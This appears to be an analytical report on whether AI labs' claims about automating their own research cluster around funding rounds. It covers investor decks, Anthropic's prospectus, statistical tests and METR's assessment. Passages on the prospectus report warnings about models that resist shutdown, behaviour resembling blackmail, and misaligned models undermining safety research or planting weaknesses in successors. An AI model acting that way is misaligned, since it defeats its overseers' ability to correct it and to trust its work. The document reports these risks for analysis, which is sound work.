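A colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, then told the audience that OpenAI's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. The two statements can both be true. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of such tasks and 45% of those successes need no intervention, they complete 36% of all the tasks alone. The developers in the audience heard how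 often the agents worked alone, rather than the report's measure of how often people had to step in.

The September claims are the table's clearest examples of claims made with no raise nearby. The main doubt concerns a tender offer that, according to Axios, OpenAI was preparing in June. If that sale took place in the autumn, the September claims were made close to a raise, and the people who produced the figures may have been among the sellers.

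### Google, Meta and xAI

Google could serve as a partial control. It pays for most of its AI research with profits from its other businesses, so it has less need to impress investors by a particular date. If Google made similar claims at about the same times as OpenAI and Anthropic, progress in AI would be a better explanation for those claims than fundraising. If Google were much more cautious about equally capable systems, fundraising would seem a more likely explanation for the other labs' claims, although Google's caution could also come from its legal department.

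This comparison has several problems. Google also planned its own large raise in 2026. Its parent company's shares trade every day, so it always has some reason to please investors. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it benefits when investors believe Anthropic's claims. In April it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which gave it even more to gain.

Meta also pays for much of its AI work from the profits of an established business and, unlike Google, has no large investment in Anthropic to complicate the comparison. Both companies speak to investors every quarter on dates they can't easily move, so automation figures given then would be more useful for comparison than remarks in occasional interviews.

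xAI, which is part of SpaceX, had a huge raise but perhaps a weaker reason to boast about automated research. SpaceX was due to start trading on June 12, 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026), and CBS News puts the amount it raised at $75 billion. Its investors were buying a rocket and satellite business along with an AI lab. If AI accounted for a third of the company's value, a claim that made the lab look 30% more valuable would have raised the value of the whole company by only 10%. At Anthropic, the same claim would have raised it by nearly the full 30%.

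That makes xAI a useful case for telling hype apart from ordinary competition. If it made as many claims as Anthropic before its listing, rivalry between labs or the personalities of their leaders would probably explain the claims better than the expected gain from a higher share price. The comparison would have to account for quiet-period rules, because SpaceX was close to selling shares in May and June while Anthropic and OpenAI had only submitted drafts.

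### How the rules change the count

The number of claims near a raise depends heavily on what counts as near. If near means within the 30 days before a raise, Clark's forecast qualifies. Pachocki's interview also qualifies if OpenAI announced its March round after the interview appeared, so the total is one or two of the seven claims.

If the window also covers the 30 days after a raise, the total is three, including *When AI builds itself* and the interview, which then falls inside the window whatever the date of the round. Counting announcements of draft prospectuses as raises would add the Altman and Pachocki essay, for a total of four. Depending on the window and the definition of a raise, someone could honestly describe the same record as "one in seven" or "more than half".

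The wider windows are easier to apply, but they include claims made too late to affect the raise they are matched with. Anthropic's June essay, for example, came seven days after Series H. The 167 days from the essay to the listing are more relevant, and few people would call that close.

The two June essays also shouldn't count as separate evidence. Between June 1 and June 12, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a draft prospectus and published an essay, while SpaceX prepared to start trading. The companies were competing for many of the same investors and could see what the others were publishing. If SpaceX's listing prompted Anthropic to announce its plans, and Anthropic's announcements prompted OpenAI to hurry, then SpaceX's choice of listing date could explain why all of these events happened so close together.

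## What leaked decks and the prospectus told investors

A lab that exaggerates to raise money might save its boldest claims for investors. The dated record would miss these claims because it covers only public statements. But journalists have seen a few documents that labs prepared for investors, and anyone can read the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. We can use these to compare what labs told investors with what they told the public.

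### Anthropic's 2023 deck

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on the investor deck for Anthropic's Series C round. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the time. It expected to spend $1 billion on the model over the next 18 months.

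Anthropic told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It also forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", which gave investors a strong reason to invest immediately. Anthropic was younger than OpenAI and trying to overtake it, so it needed investors to believe that it still had time to catch up but that other companies soon would not.

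Anthropic raised the money it sought, including $4.5 billion in early 2025. It is harder to tell whether the company built what it had promised, because there is no standard unit for measuring "ten times more capable."

TechCrunch did give one measurable detail, Anthropic's estimate that training the model would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations. TechCrunch described this as several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest existing models. But rough outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 about three weeks before the article. Anthropic may have made the slides before GPT-4 came out, and a claim to be far ahead of existing AI can go out of date during a single funding round.

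The forecast about uncatchable leaders can't be settled yet, since the cycles after 2026 have hardly begun, but the early evidence is mostly against it. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and other rivals in the third quarter of 2026. People disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion for the quarter, but a company with some of the best models of 2026 evidently could lose ground within the year.

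A weaker version of the forecast, that no company outside the leading group can catch up, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's gains on Anthropic don't count against this version, because OpenAI was already in that group in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) contrasts the deck with Anthropic's public statements. In 2023 the company publicly warned that using advanced AI in AI research could make catastrophic risks arrive sooner. The institute, which campaigns against building AI that can improve itself, argues that Anthropic was meanwhile pitching exactly that to investors. (The institute published this ahead of Anthropic's listing and urged people to weigh the danger before investing, so labs aren't the only ones with investors in mind.)

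The institute cites the deck's phrase "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" as evidence, but I don't think it supports much. TechCrunch took it as a reference to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. People design and run that process, so it is very different from an AI system that builds its successor.

The forecast about leaders pulling away is better evidence for the institute's case, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere in public. If AI speeds up AI research, progress becomes harder to control and whoever is ahead tends to get further ahead. Someone who believed this would have reason to warn the public and to tell investors to hurry. The company seems to have chosen which consequence to stress for each audience.

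### Which documents leak

The investor documents that have leaked since then contain more about finances than about research. According to Thurrott's *Anthropic Announces $50 Billion AI Infrastructure Plans*, The Wall Street Journal obtained internal financial documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that Anthropic would become profitable long before OpenAI.

The Decoder reported that Anthropic expected its gross margin to rise from −94% in 2024 to 50% in 2025 and as much as 77% by 2028. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so a margin of −94% means that Anthropic spent $1.94 on those costs for each dollar it earned. This forecast is bold too, but investors can later check it against the company's accounts, while they have no comparable way to check a forecast about automated research.

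The labs may have told investors more about automating research than these leaks show. A financial reporter with a long document will probably print the revenue forecasts and leave out much of the rest. Even from the 2023 deck, the public has seen only a few sentences and figures, which a reporter picked because they were striking.

Leaks usually happen because someone gains from them. A company or its bank may want other investors to hear how ambitious the plans are. A rival may want to embarrass the company, and an employee may be alarmed by what it is telling investors. All of them have more reason to leak a deck that promises to transform the world than one that promises steady sales growth.

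A leaked deck is good evidence of what one company told investors, but poor evidence of how often companies say such things. Suppose AI companies have shown investors 300 decks, 60 of which include a promise to automate AI research. If reporters obtain 10% of those 60 and 2% of the other 240, they will see about six decks with the promise and five without. More than half of the leaked decks would then contain the promise, although only a fifth of all decks do. With so few leaks, that fraction would also depend heavily on chance.

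Decks from startups founded to automate AI research would make a useful comparison, because those companies have little else to sell. If a large lab with a thriving business made equally strong promises about automating research, we could be more confident that it thought investors would pay for them.

### "Closing the loop"

A prospectus avoids most of these problems. Every company that lists through a registered offering has to publish one, and outsiders can read all of it, not just the parts somebody chose to leak.

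The law also gives the company more reason to be careful, because buyers can generally sue over a false statement or serious omission in a prospectus without proving intent to deceive. The threat of lawsuits matters because, as Anthropic states on the cover of its filing, neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Anthropic's June essay and October prospectus both discuss "closing the loop", meaning that AI would build and train its own successors. The essay lists this last in a timeline of how Anthropic's work had changed, under the date "20XX?". Anthropic wrote there that agents "could become capable enough" to do this, but that it had not yet reached that point and the outcome was not inevitable.

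According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in the prospectus is to close the loop, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

| | June essay | October prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the loop | A possible future stage | The core business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Code that Claude writes | More than 80% | More than 90% |
| Danger of very fast progress | People might lose control of AI | Safety measures might not keep up, which could hurt the business |
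| Slowing down | The world should have the option | Anthropic won't do it alone, in Mowshowitz's reading |

The most important difference is in how Anthropic described closing the loop. Someone who read only the essay might have thought that Anthropic saw self-improving AI as a worrying trend it had noticed, and would be content if the loop never closed. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it was trying to close the loop and thought its future depended on doing so.

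Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to prospective investors that it is the company's "competitive advantage". The two messages do contrast, but the prospectus is a public document, so Anthropic gave both to the public, nearly five months apart.

There is also an innocent explanation for the difference. A company has to describe its plans, and anything its success depends on, in a prospectus but not in an essay. If Anthropic's leaders thought the company would fail without automated research, leaving this out of the prospectus would have been risky. The prospectus is therefore probably the better guide to what Anthropic intends.

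The prospectus is less reliable on whether the plan will work. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, notes skeptics' view that a prospectus is partly promotion and that talk of self-improving models may be a sales pitch. Buyers would find it hard to win a lawsuit over a plan that Anthropic sincerely held but failed to carry out. The pitch also resembles the one in the 2023 deck, in which the models of 2025 and 2026 would decide the race. By late 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that the race was still open and that automated research would decide it.

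The code figure deserves more trust. The institute, citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that Claude was writing over 90% of its code. If this uses the same measure as the essay's figure of more than 80%, the share written by people roughly halved in about five months. Anthropic published this higher number in a document it could be sued over, which makes it unlikely that the company invented or badly inflated the June figure to impress investors, but doesn't make the figure a better measure of how fast research is going.

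### TheStreet's test

On June 10, 2026, the financial news site TheStreet proposed a way to tell whether Anthropic had meant the warning in its essay. According to the article, which also appeared in the Miami Herald as *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement*, the warning was real if the language about slowing down got past the lawyers and bankers and into the risk factors, the section of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. Otherwise, the article implied, the essay had served another purpose. Leo Fan, the founder of a computing startup, gave investors similar advice in the article, telling them to "price the disclosure, not the press release".

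Anthropic's prospectus did warn investors about the dangers of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and notes that the company admits people inside Anthropic share this concern. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that AI contributes to the company's research.

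Anthropic addressed a technical problem that TheStreet had raised: the same family of models may both write the code and check it. Nolan reports that the company told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models were misaligned, pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, they could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models.

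The prospectus kept less of the language about slowing down. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company, but will do the rest of what it calls pacing the frontier only if the whole industry does. This is at most a small retreat from the June essay, in which Anthropic asked for the world to have the option of slowing down but didn't promise to slow down by itself.

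Anthropic has some legal room to slow down, which it describes on the cover of the prospectus, where investors are more likely to see it than in the risk factors. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This permits a costly pause but doesn't require one.

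Anthropic passed the test on danger and only partly passed it on slowing down. But the test is weaker than TheStreet suggested, because lawyers have good reasons to keep a warning whether or not the company's leaders believe it. A risk factor protects the company if the risk comes true. Once Anthropic had published an essay about people losing control of AI, omitting the danger from the prospectus would have given an argument to any shareholder who sued after an accident.

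TheStreet also wrote that the deciding document had not been written yet, but Anthropic had submitted a draft nine days earlier, before it published the essay. Some of the warnings may already have been in that draft.

A leaked later draft gives a small check on what the lawyers and bankers changed. *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a version that Reuters had seen by September 29, almost four weeks before the public filing. That draft already warned of existential risk, models that resist being shut down, and behavior resembling blackmail. All three warnings remained in the public version, but removing them after Reuters had published them would have attracted a lot of attention.

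The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus may mostly reflect cautious lawyers and a complicated business, though many reporters treated it as a sign of candor. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a count of 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't seen as a threat to humanity. Ortutay reports that the section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX's took up about 38 pages.

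Mowshowitz's impression was nearly the opposite of the reporters'. He thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and otherwise tried to sound like a normal company. Ortutay quotes a passage that does use the passive voice, in which the danger is greatest if AI systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". It doesn't specify who might allow this, although Anthropic is an obvious candidate, given its plan to close the loop.

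Elsewhere, the company told investors that its success depends on building the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures, as Mills reports. It also warned, according to Nolan, that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline. That warning is fairly close to one of the joke risk factors that Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had published in September, "We do not know how our products work."

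Warnings like these can also help sell shares. Ortutay suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. A statement that models increasingly do the company's research is a warning to readers thinking about safety, but readers thinking about next year's products will take it as a research-automation claim. We can't infer from its place in the risk factors which effect Anthropic wanted.

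A promise that would cost the company money to keep would be better evidence of sincerity. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", according to the institute. "If at all" is hard to reconcile with a business plan that depends on achieving it. A week after the public filing, the company moved partway back toward that caution in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which also warned that it might soon reach its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. IT之家 reports that Anthropic added that it did not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control. An intention and a possible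 policy change are much weaker than a commitment, and they leave Anthropic free to automate nearly all of the work.

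## Testing whether the claims cluster more than chance would produce

Some claims will fall near a capital raise by chance, so a count of them means little until we know how many to expect. Anthropic is the easiest lab to test because its raises have firm dates. Between January 1, 2025 and its first day of trading on November 19, 2026, a period of 688 days, it announced four private rounds (on March 3 and September 2, 2025, and February 12 and May 28, 2026) and priced its listing on November 18, 2026. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares, gives the same dates for the four rounds. GIC (2026), which co-led the February round, also confirms its date. The calculations below use these five raises and initially leave out investments by suppliers.

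### Almost every day comes before a raise

Lang and Lundholm found that issuers began increasing their disclosures about six months before they sold shares. Six-month windows before each of Anthropic's five raises cover every day of the period except the last two. They cover even the longest gap between raises, the 183 days from March to September 2025, because the window for the September round opens the day before the March round was announced.

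Anthropic sold shares about every five months, so any claim it published, whatever its date, would count as coming before a raise. That leaves no other period to compare with. The design suits companies that sell shares once every few years.

The 90-day windows that Shroff and colleagues used are only a little better, since they cover 421 days, or 61% of the period. Thirty-day windows cover 150 days, or 22%, and leave 538 days for comparison, but they could miss the claims that matter. Bloomberg reported investors' offers for Anthropic's May 2026 round 37 days before the round was announced, so a claim meant to influence those offers would have come before the 30-day window opened.

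### What chance would produce

The dated record has only two Anthropic claims, so suppose that a thorough search turned up twelve. (This number is hypothetical, as are the counts below.) If Anthropic paid no attention to its raises when it published, each claim would have a probability of p = 150/688 = 0.218 of landing in a 30-day window, and we should expect two or three of the twelve to do so. The probability that exactly i of them do is

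C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i),

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i claims out of twelve. Adding this up from five to twelve gives 0.10, and from six to twelve gives 0.03. By the usual 5% standard, five claims in the windows would be unremarkable and six would be evidence of clustering.

The two real claims are weak evidence on whether claims cluster around funding rounds. Clark's forecast falls in a window and *When AI builds itself* doesn't. The probability that at least one of two claims would fall in a window by chance is 39%.

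Even with twelve claims, I wouldn't put much weight on a result of 0.03, because the formula assumes that claims are independent and equally likely on any day. Labs tend to publish in bursts. If the twelve claims came as six pairs, with the claims in each pair published within a few days of each other, then six claims in the windows would amount to three pairs out of six, and the probability of at least that many is 0.12.

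Claims and funding rounds also became more common over time. The windows cover 16% of the days in 2025 and 28% in 2026. If Anthropic had made all twelve claims in 2026 because it had more to report by then, the probability of six or more falling in the windows would be 9%.

The result also depends on which raises are counted. Adding the investments by Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025 and by Amazon and Google in April 2026 increases the coverage to 31% of the period and the probability of six or more to 14%. Including Google's investment in early 2025 could increase that probability further.

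The test is also likely to miss a real effect. Suppose Anthropic made claims at twice its normal rate during the windows, which would be a large effect. About 36% of its claims would then fall inside them, but the probability of six or more out of twelve doing so would be only 23%. To detect a doubling four times out of five, a researcher would need about 60 claims.

### The choice of window

*When AI builds itself* drew the most suspicion for its timing. It appeared seven days after Anthropic announced its Series H and 167 days before the company priced its listing, so whether it counts as close to a funding event depends on the window used.

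| Window around each raise | Days covered | Is the June essay inside? | Claims needed inside, out of 12, to pass the 5% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before | 150 (22%) | No | 6 |
| 60 days before | 300 (44%) | No | 9 |
| 90 days before | 421 (61%) | No | 11 |
| Six months before | 686 (almost 100%) | Yes | No number is enough |
| 30 days before and after | 276 (40%) | Yes | 9 |

A wider window includes more claims, but each claim is also more likely to fall inside it by chance. Someone who noticed the June essay, widened the window to include it and still used the odds for the 30-day window would badly overstate the evidence.

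Trying all the windows and reporting the best one is also a mistake. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. These windows overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. The researcher has to choose the window before looking at the claims.

Dating the claims also involves choices. A footnote in the June essay refers readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report that accompanied the model, for more on the poll in which research staff estimated a fourfold increase in output. That model came out before Series H. If its system card included the estimate, Anthropic first made this claim before the round, not a week after it.

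### Other reasons for the dates to line up

Suppose a good test did find clustering. Fundraising would be only one of several possible causes.

Model launches are probably the strongest rival explanation for any clustering. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on the day it announced its Series H (Chowdhry 2026, *Anthropic*). Series E and Series G also came soon after launches, so at least three of the four private rounds were announced on the day of a launch or soon after one. A launch also gives a lab new figures to publish. Anthropic tests every new model on the same task, speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times by April 2026.

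If model launches explain the clustering, claims should also appear around launches when no funding round is near. The launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a useful case, because Anthropic's next private round was more than three months away. A researcher could check whether Anthropic said as much about automated research that month as it did around launches that coincided with a round.

Labs also reply to each other. Altman and Pachocki published their essay four days after Anthropic's and on the same day as OpenAI's filing notice. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* said the essay and the filing notice were unlikely to have coincided by chance, and called the essay an implicit investor pitch. But parts of the essay look like a reply to Anthropic. Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future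 we want" and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. If replies explain the pattern, a lab's claims should come within days of a rival's, even at labs that aren't raising money.

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. This figure wouldn't qualify for the dated record because it covers all of Google's code, not just AI research. It suggests that companies publish such numbers even when they don't urgently need investors' money, although Google was planning to raise money itself that year.

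Policy debates could also prompt claims, in which case claims should follow bills, hearings and summits. Anthropic, for example, wanted governments and other labs to discuss a coordinated slowdown, and it relied mainly on internal figures to show that the subject was urgent.

Real progress attracts both money and publicity. This explains why a lab that is doing well makes more claims and raises money more often than one that isn't, but it does less to explain why a single lab's claims would cluster around its funding rounds. Anthropic reported that the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling roughly every four months. Progress that steady should make claims more frequent over time, without a burst before each round.

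*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against judging the labs' claims by how much investors were willing to pay, because the companies that invest the most often have the most aggressive timelines. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and build AI themselves, so their investments don't independently confirm Anthropic's claims.

### Marketing or disclosure

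Many commentators thought the timing of Anthropic's claims revealed its motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers suspected an attempt to build hype before the listing. A Fudan University commentary also noted that the call for a slowdown came close to the filing. *Anthropic's "AI Builds Itself" Story Lands Right on IPO Schedule* (2026), from the marketing trade site State of Brand, made the fullest case for this view.

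State of Brand argued that a valuation near $1 trillion requires investors to believe in an advantage that compounds, and that "our product is now building our product" is the ideal story to persuade them. It didn't accuse Anthropic of inventing its numbers. Publishing through the Anthropic Institute makes boasting look like a public service. The company gives up nothing by offering to pause, because the offer applies only if rivals verifiably pause too.

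The site also complained, fairly, that the impressive numbers are repeated more widely than the caveats. InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) reported that the average Anthropic employee was handling eight times as much output per day. Anthropic's figure was for lines of code, and the company warned that it overstated the productivity gain.

The timing adds little to the critics' case, because they could have made the same accusation in January (just before Series G), in April (during the Series H talks), or at any time between June and the listing.

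Critics also disagree about Anthropic's motives. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), analyst Rob Enderle said that the productivity gains were probably legitimate, but that Anthropic was hyping its progress to investors, partly to suggest that it needs "massive, ongoing funding" to manage the technology safely. A company with that motive would make claims all the time. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt its competitors. If he were right, the claims would be tied to legislation, but Anthropic denies the accusation.

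Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on" the hype about self-improvement, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. If he is right, claims should cluster across labs regardless of which one is raising money. A raise-window test checks whether claims cluster around funding rounds, and only a narrower version of Enderle's theory, in which Anthropic times its claims to suit particular sales, predicts that pattern.

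Anthropic says it makes these claims because the public should know what is happening inside AI companies. Clark told Axios that the motivation "has always been: Tell the whole story". In its May agenda, Anthropic (2026) said it would publish findings to help governments, outside organizations and the public make better decisions about AI. It also asked how to measure the overall speed of AI research, and whether such measurements could give early warning of self-improvement.

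Some details of the June essay fit this explanation well. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step than its researchers had, and the best model did so 64% of the time. Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It added in a footnote that on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have left out the second result, although it could also expect most readers to miss a footnote.

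Nolan questions Anthropic's sincerity on different grounds, noting that in February 2026 the company dropped its promise never to train an AI system without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. But Anthropic said then that it wouldn't help if it alone stopped, and in June it made much the same argument about a pause, so its position was at least consistent.

If Anthropic wants to inform the public, it will probably keep publishing the staff poll and its other measures even when they get worse. If it was mainly marketing the listing, it will probably drop or replace them now that it has the money.

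The most informative months will come after the lock-ups end, because silence during the quiet period proves nothing and insiders waiting to sell still benefit from a high share price.

### A stronger design

No published study appears to have tested whether research-automation claims cluster around funding rounds. The closest is *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), which examines 61 public documents, including announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic from January 2025 to October 2026. It records whether various business arrangements came before or after funding rounds. It is about how AI companies make money, so it doesn't test claims about automated research.

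A proper study would start by collecting every candidate statement from the labs' websites, system cards and interviews. It should use the original documents because secondhand accounts contain mistakes (State of Brand, for instance, dates the June essay to June 5). People who don't know the dates would then decide which statements count, what kind of claim each one makes and how bold it is. Otherwise, someone who suspects hype may be quicker to count a borderline statement that appeared just before a round. The study would also have to remove model names from the text, since "Opus 4.8" reveals the month.

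*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to classify its documents. This saves a lot of work, but an AI model may be able to identify a well-known post and its date from its training data. Using an OpenAI tool to judge OpenAI and its main rival also seems unwise without human checks.

The hardest part is finding out when investors were negotiating. A lab that files to go public must list its unregistered share sales from the previous three years in its registration statement, and contracts attached to the filing may show when investors signed. Signing dates are more useful than announcement dates, but they don't show when talks began. The researcher could end each window at signing and test several assumptions, chosen in advance, about how long the talks lasted.

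Better records would also show which money a claim could have affected. Forge divides Series H into four classes of shares. Investors bought about $59.5 billion of shares at $589.01 each and the other $5.5 billion at $50.48 or $20.93, presumably because older agreements had fixed the lower prices. Nothing Anthropic published in May could have raised those lower prices. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Google pays when Anthropic reaches such a target, the payment shouldn't count as a separate raise unless the two companies renegotiate the price.

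Once the researcher has the dates, a shuffled-date test could replace the binomial formula. The researcher would shift all the raise dates by the same number of days, moving any that run past the end of the calendar back to the beginning, and count how many claims fall in the new windows. They would repeat this for every possible shift. If fewer than 5% of the shifts capture at least as many claims as the real dates, chance is a poor explanation. Because the claims keep their original dates, bursts of publication no longer distort the odds. Limiting the shifts to a month or two would also reduce the distortion from the growing number of claims over time, but would make the test less sensitive.

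Comparing a lab's research-automation claims with its other posts, such as those about using Claude in biology, would help to separate fundraising from other explanations. If the other posts cluster before funding rounds just as much, the lab is probably just busier then, or has a new model to promote. It would also help to compare the lab with companies that weren't raising money at the time, since a policy debate or a general advance in AI should prompt claims from them too.

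Finding 60 claims would almost certainly require combining several labs, and their claims aren't independent. For example, one lab may publish a reply four days after a rival's essay. The researcher should therefore shift the dates of every lab's funding rounds by the same number of days, so that the test doesn't count the reply as a second coincidence.

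## Whether the claims held up when checked

Even a perfect test of whether claims cluster around funding rounds couldn't show whether labs exaggerate, and outsiders can rarely observe how fast a lab's research is going. The best chance to check so far came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. But the labs' own figures measure different things, and most don't measure the speed of research.

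### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's eightfold figure counts only the code that engineers merge. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of the time on a research project, and AI makes that part eight times faster. A project that took 100 days would now take 65, so research would go about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60 days. Anthropic made the same general point in its June essay and reported that human code review had become a bottleneck.

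If coding used to take half of engineers' time and each project needs a fixed amount of code, faster coding can at most double the number of projects they finish, and so the amount of code they need. An eightfold rise is therefore surprisingly large. A similar limit comes up in the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about what the eightfold figure implies. AI may also have sped up the rest of the work, or engineers may now write code they would once have done without. Anthropic gave examples of such code, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. That code may well be useful, but it doesn't make development of the next model eight times faster.

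Figures for the share of code that Claude writes are also hard to compare over time. The June figure of more than 80% covers only code merged for production. In a footnote, Anthropic added that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. If the prospectus's figure of over 90% uses this broader measure, Claude's share may not have risen between June and October.

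The staff poll comes closer to measuring the speed of research. Staff were asked about their output with Claude Mythos Preview on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, but their answers were still guesses. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in another footnote to the June essay.

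An outside estimate from that spring was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post published before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. The estimate doesn't directly contradict the poll, because it covers only engineering and mostly reflects weaker models.

The comparison of research decisions is probably the easiest of Anthropic's results to misread. The best model beat the researcher 64% of the time when the researcher had gone off course, but models won only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. If researchers choose well half the time, the best model would win about 42% of all decisions. It would win most decisions only if researchers went off course more than two-thirds of the time.

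The improvement over time is more informative, because Anthropic tested its models on the same 129 moments. Its best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But that rise amounts to about 17 decisions, and the judge was another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended. A Claude model also judged success on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the success rate reached 76% in May. Anthropic cautioned that its 52-fold speed-up on a training-code test shouldn't be read as a real-world gain, since the result depends on how much the original code could be improved.

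### OpenAI's figures

An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours and twelve minutes each uses 3.1 agent-workdays, whether the agents solve a hard problem, duplicate each other's work or watch a training run. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) noted that the number may sound like three additional researchers for every human one.

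OpenAI also reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August, and that the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. These amounts are based on customer prices rather than OpenAI's costs, and they measure how much computing researchers used, not what they produced with it. Experiments per active experimenter, a closer measure of research output, reached a record in August. But OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown significantly, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

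The most relevant evidence is how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate substantially. If agents succeed at 50 tasks out of 100, fail at 20 and the other 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 71%.

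As Gear Live (2026) noted, OpenAI graded itself against its own definition of a research intern. Human interns vary widely, so OpenAI could have justified a looser or much stricter standard.

The definition includes tasks that take a few days, but OpenAI's figure for human intervention covers only tasks of four to eight hours. People intervened in more than half of the successful ones. OpenAI reported that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they presumably need even more help with longer tasks. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

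OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't match these metrics. No outside evaluator appears to have checked them against the company's records, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on November 5, 13 days before Anthropic priced its listing.

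METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, that number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

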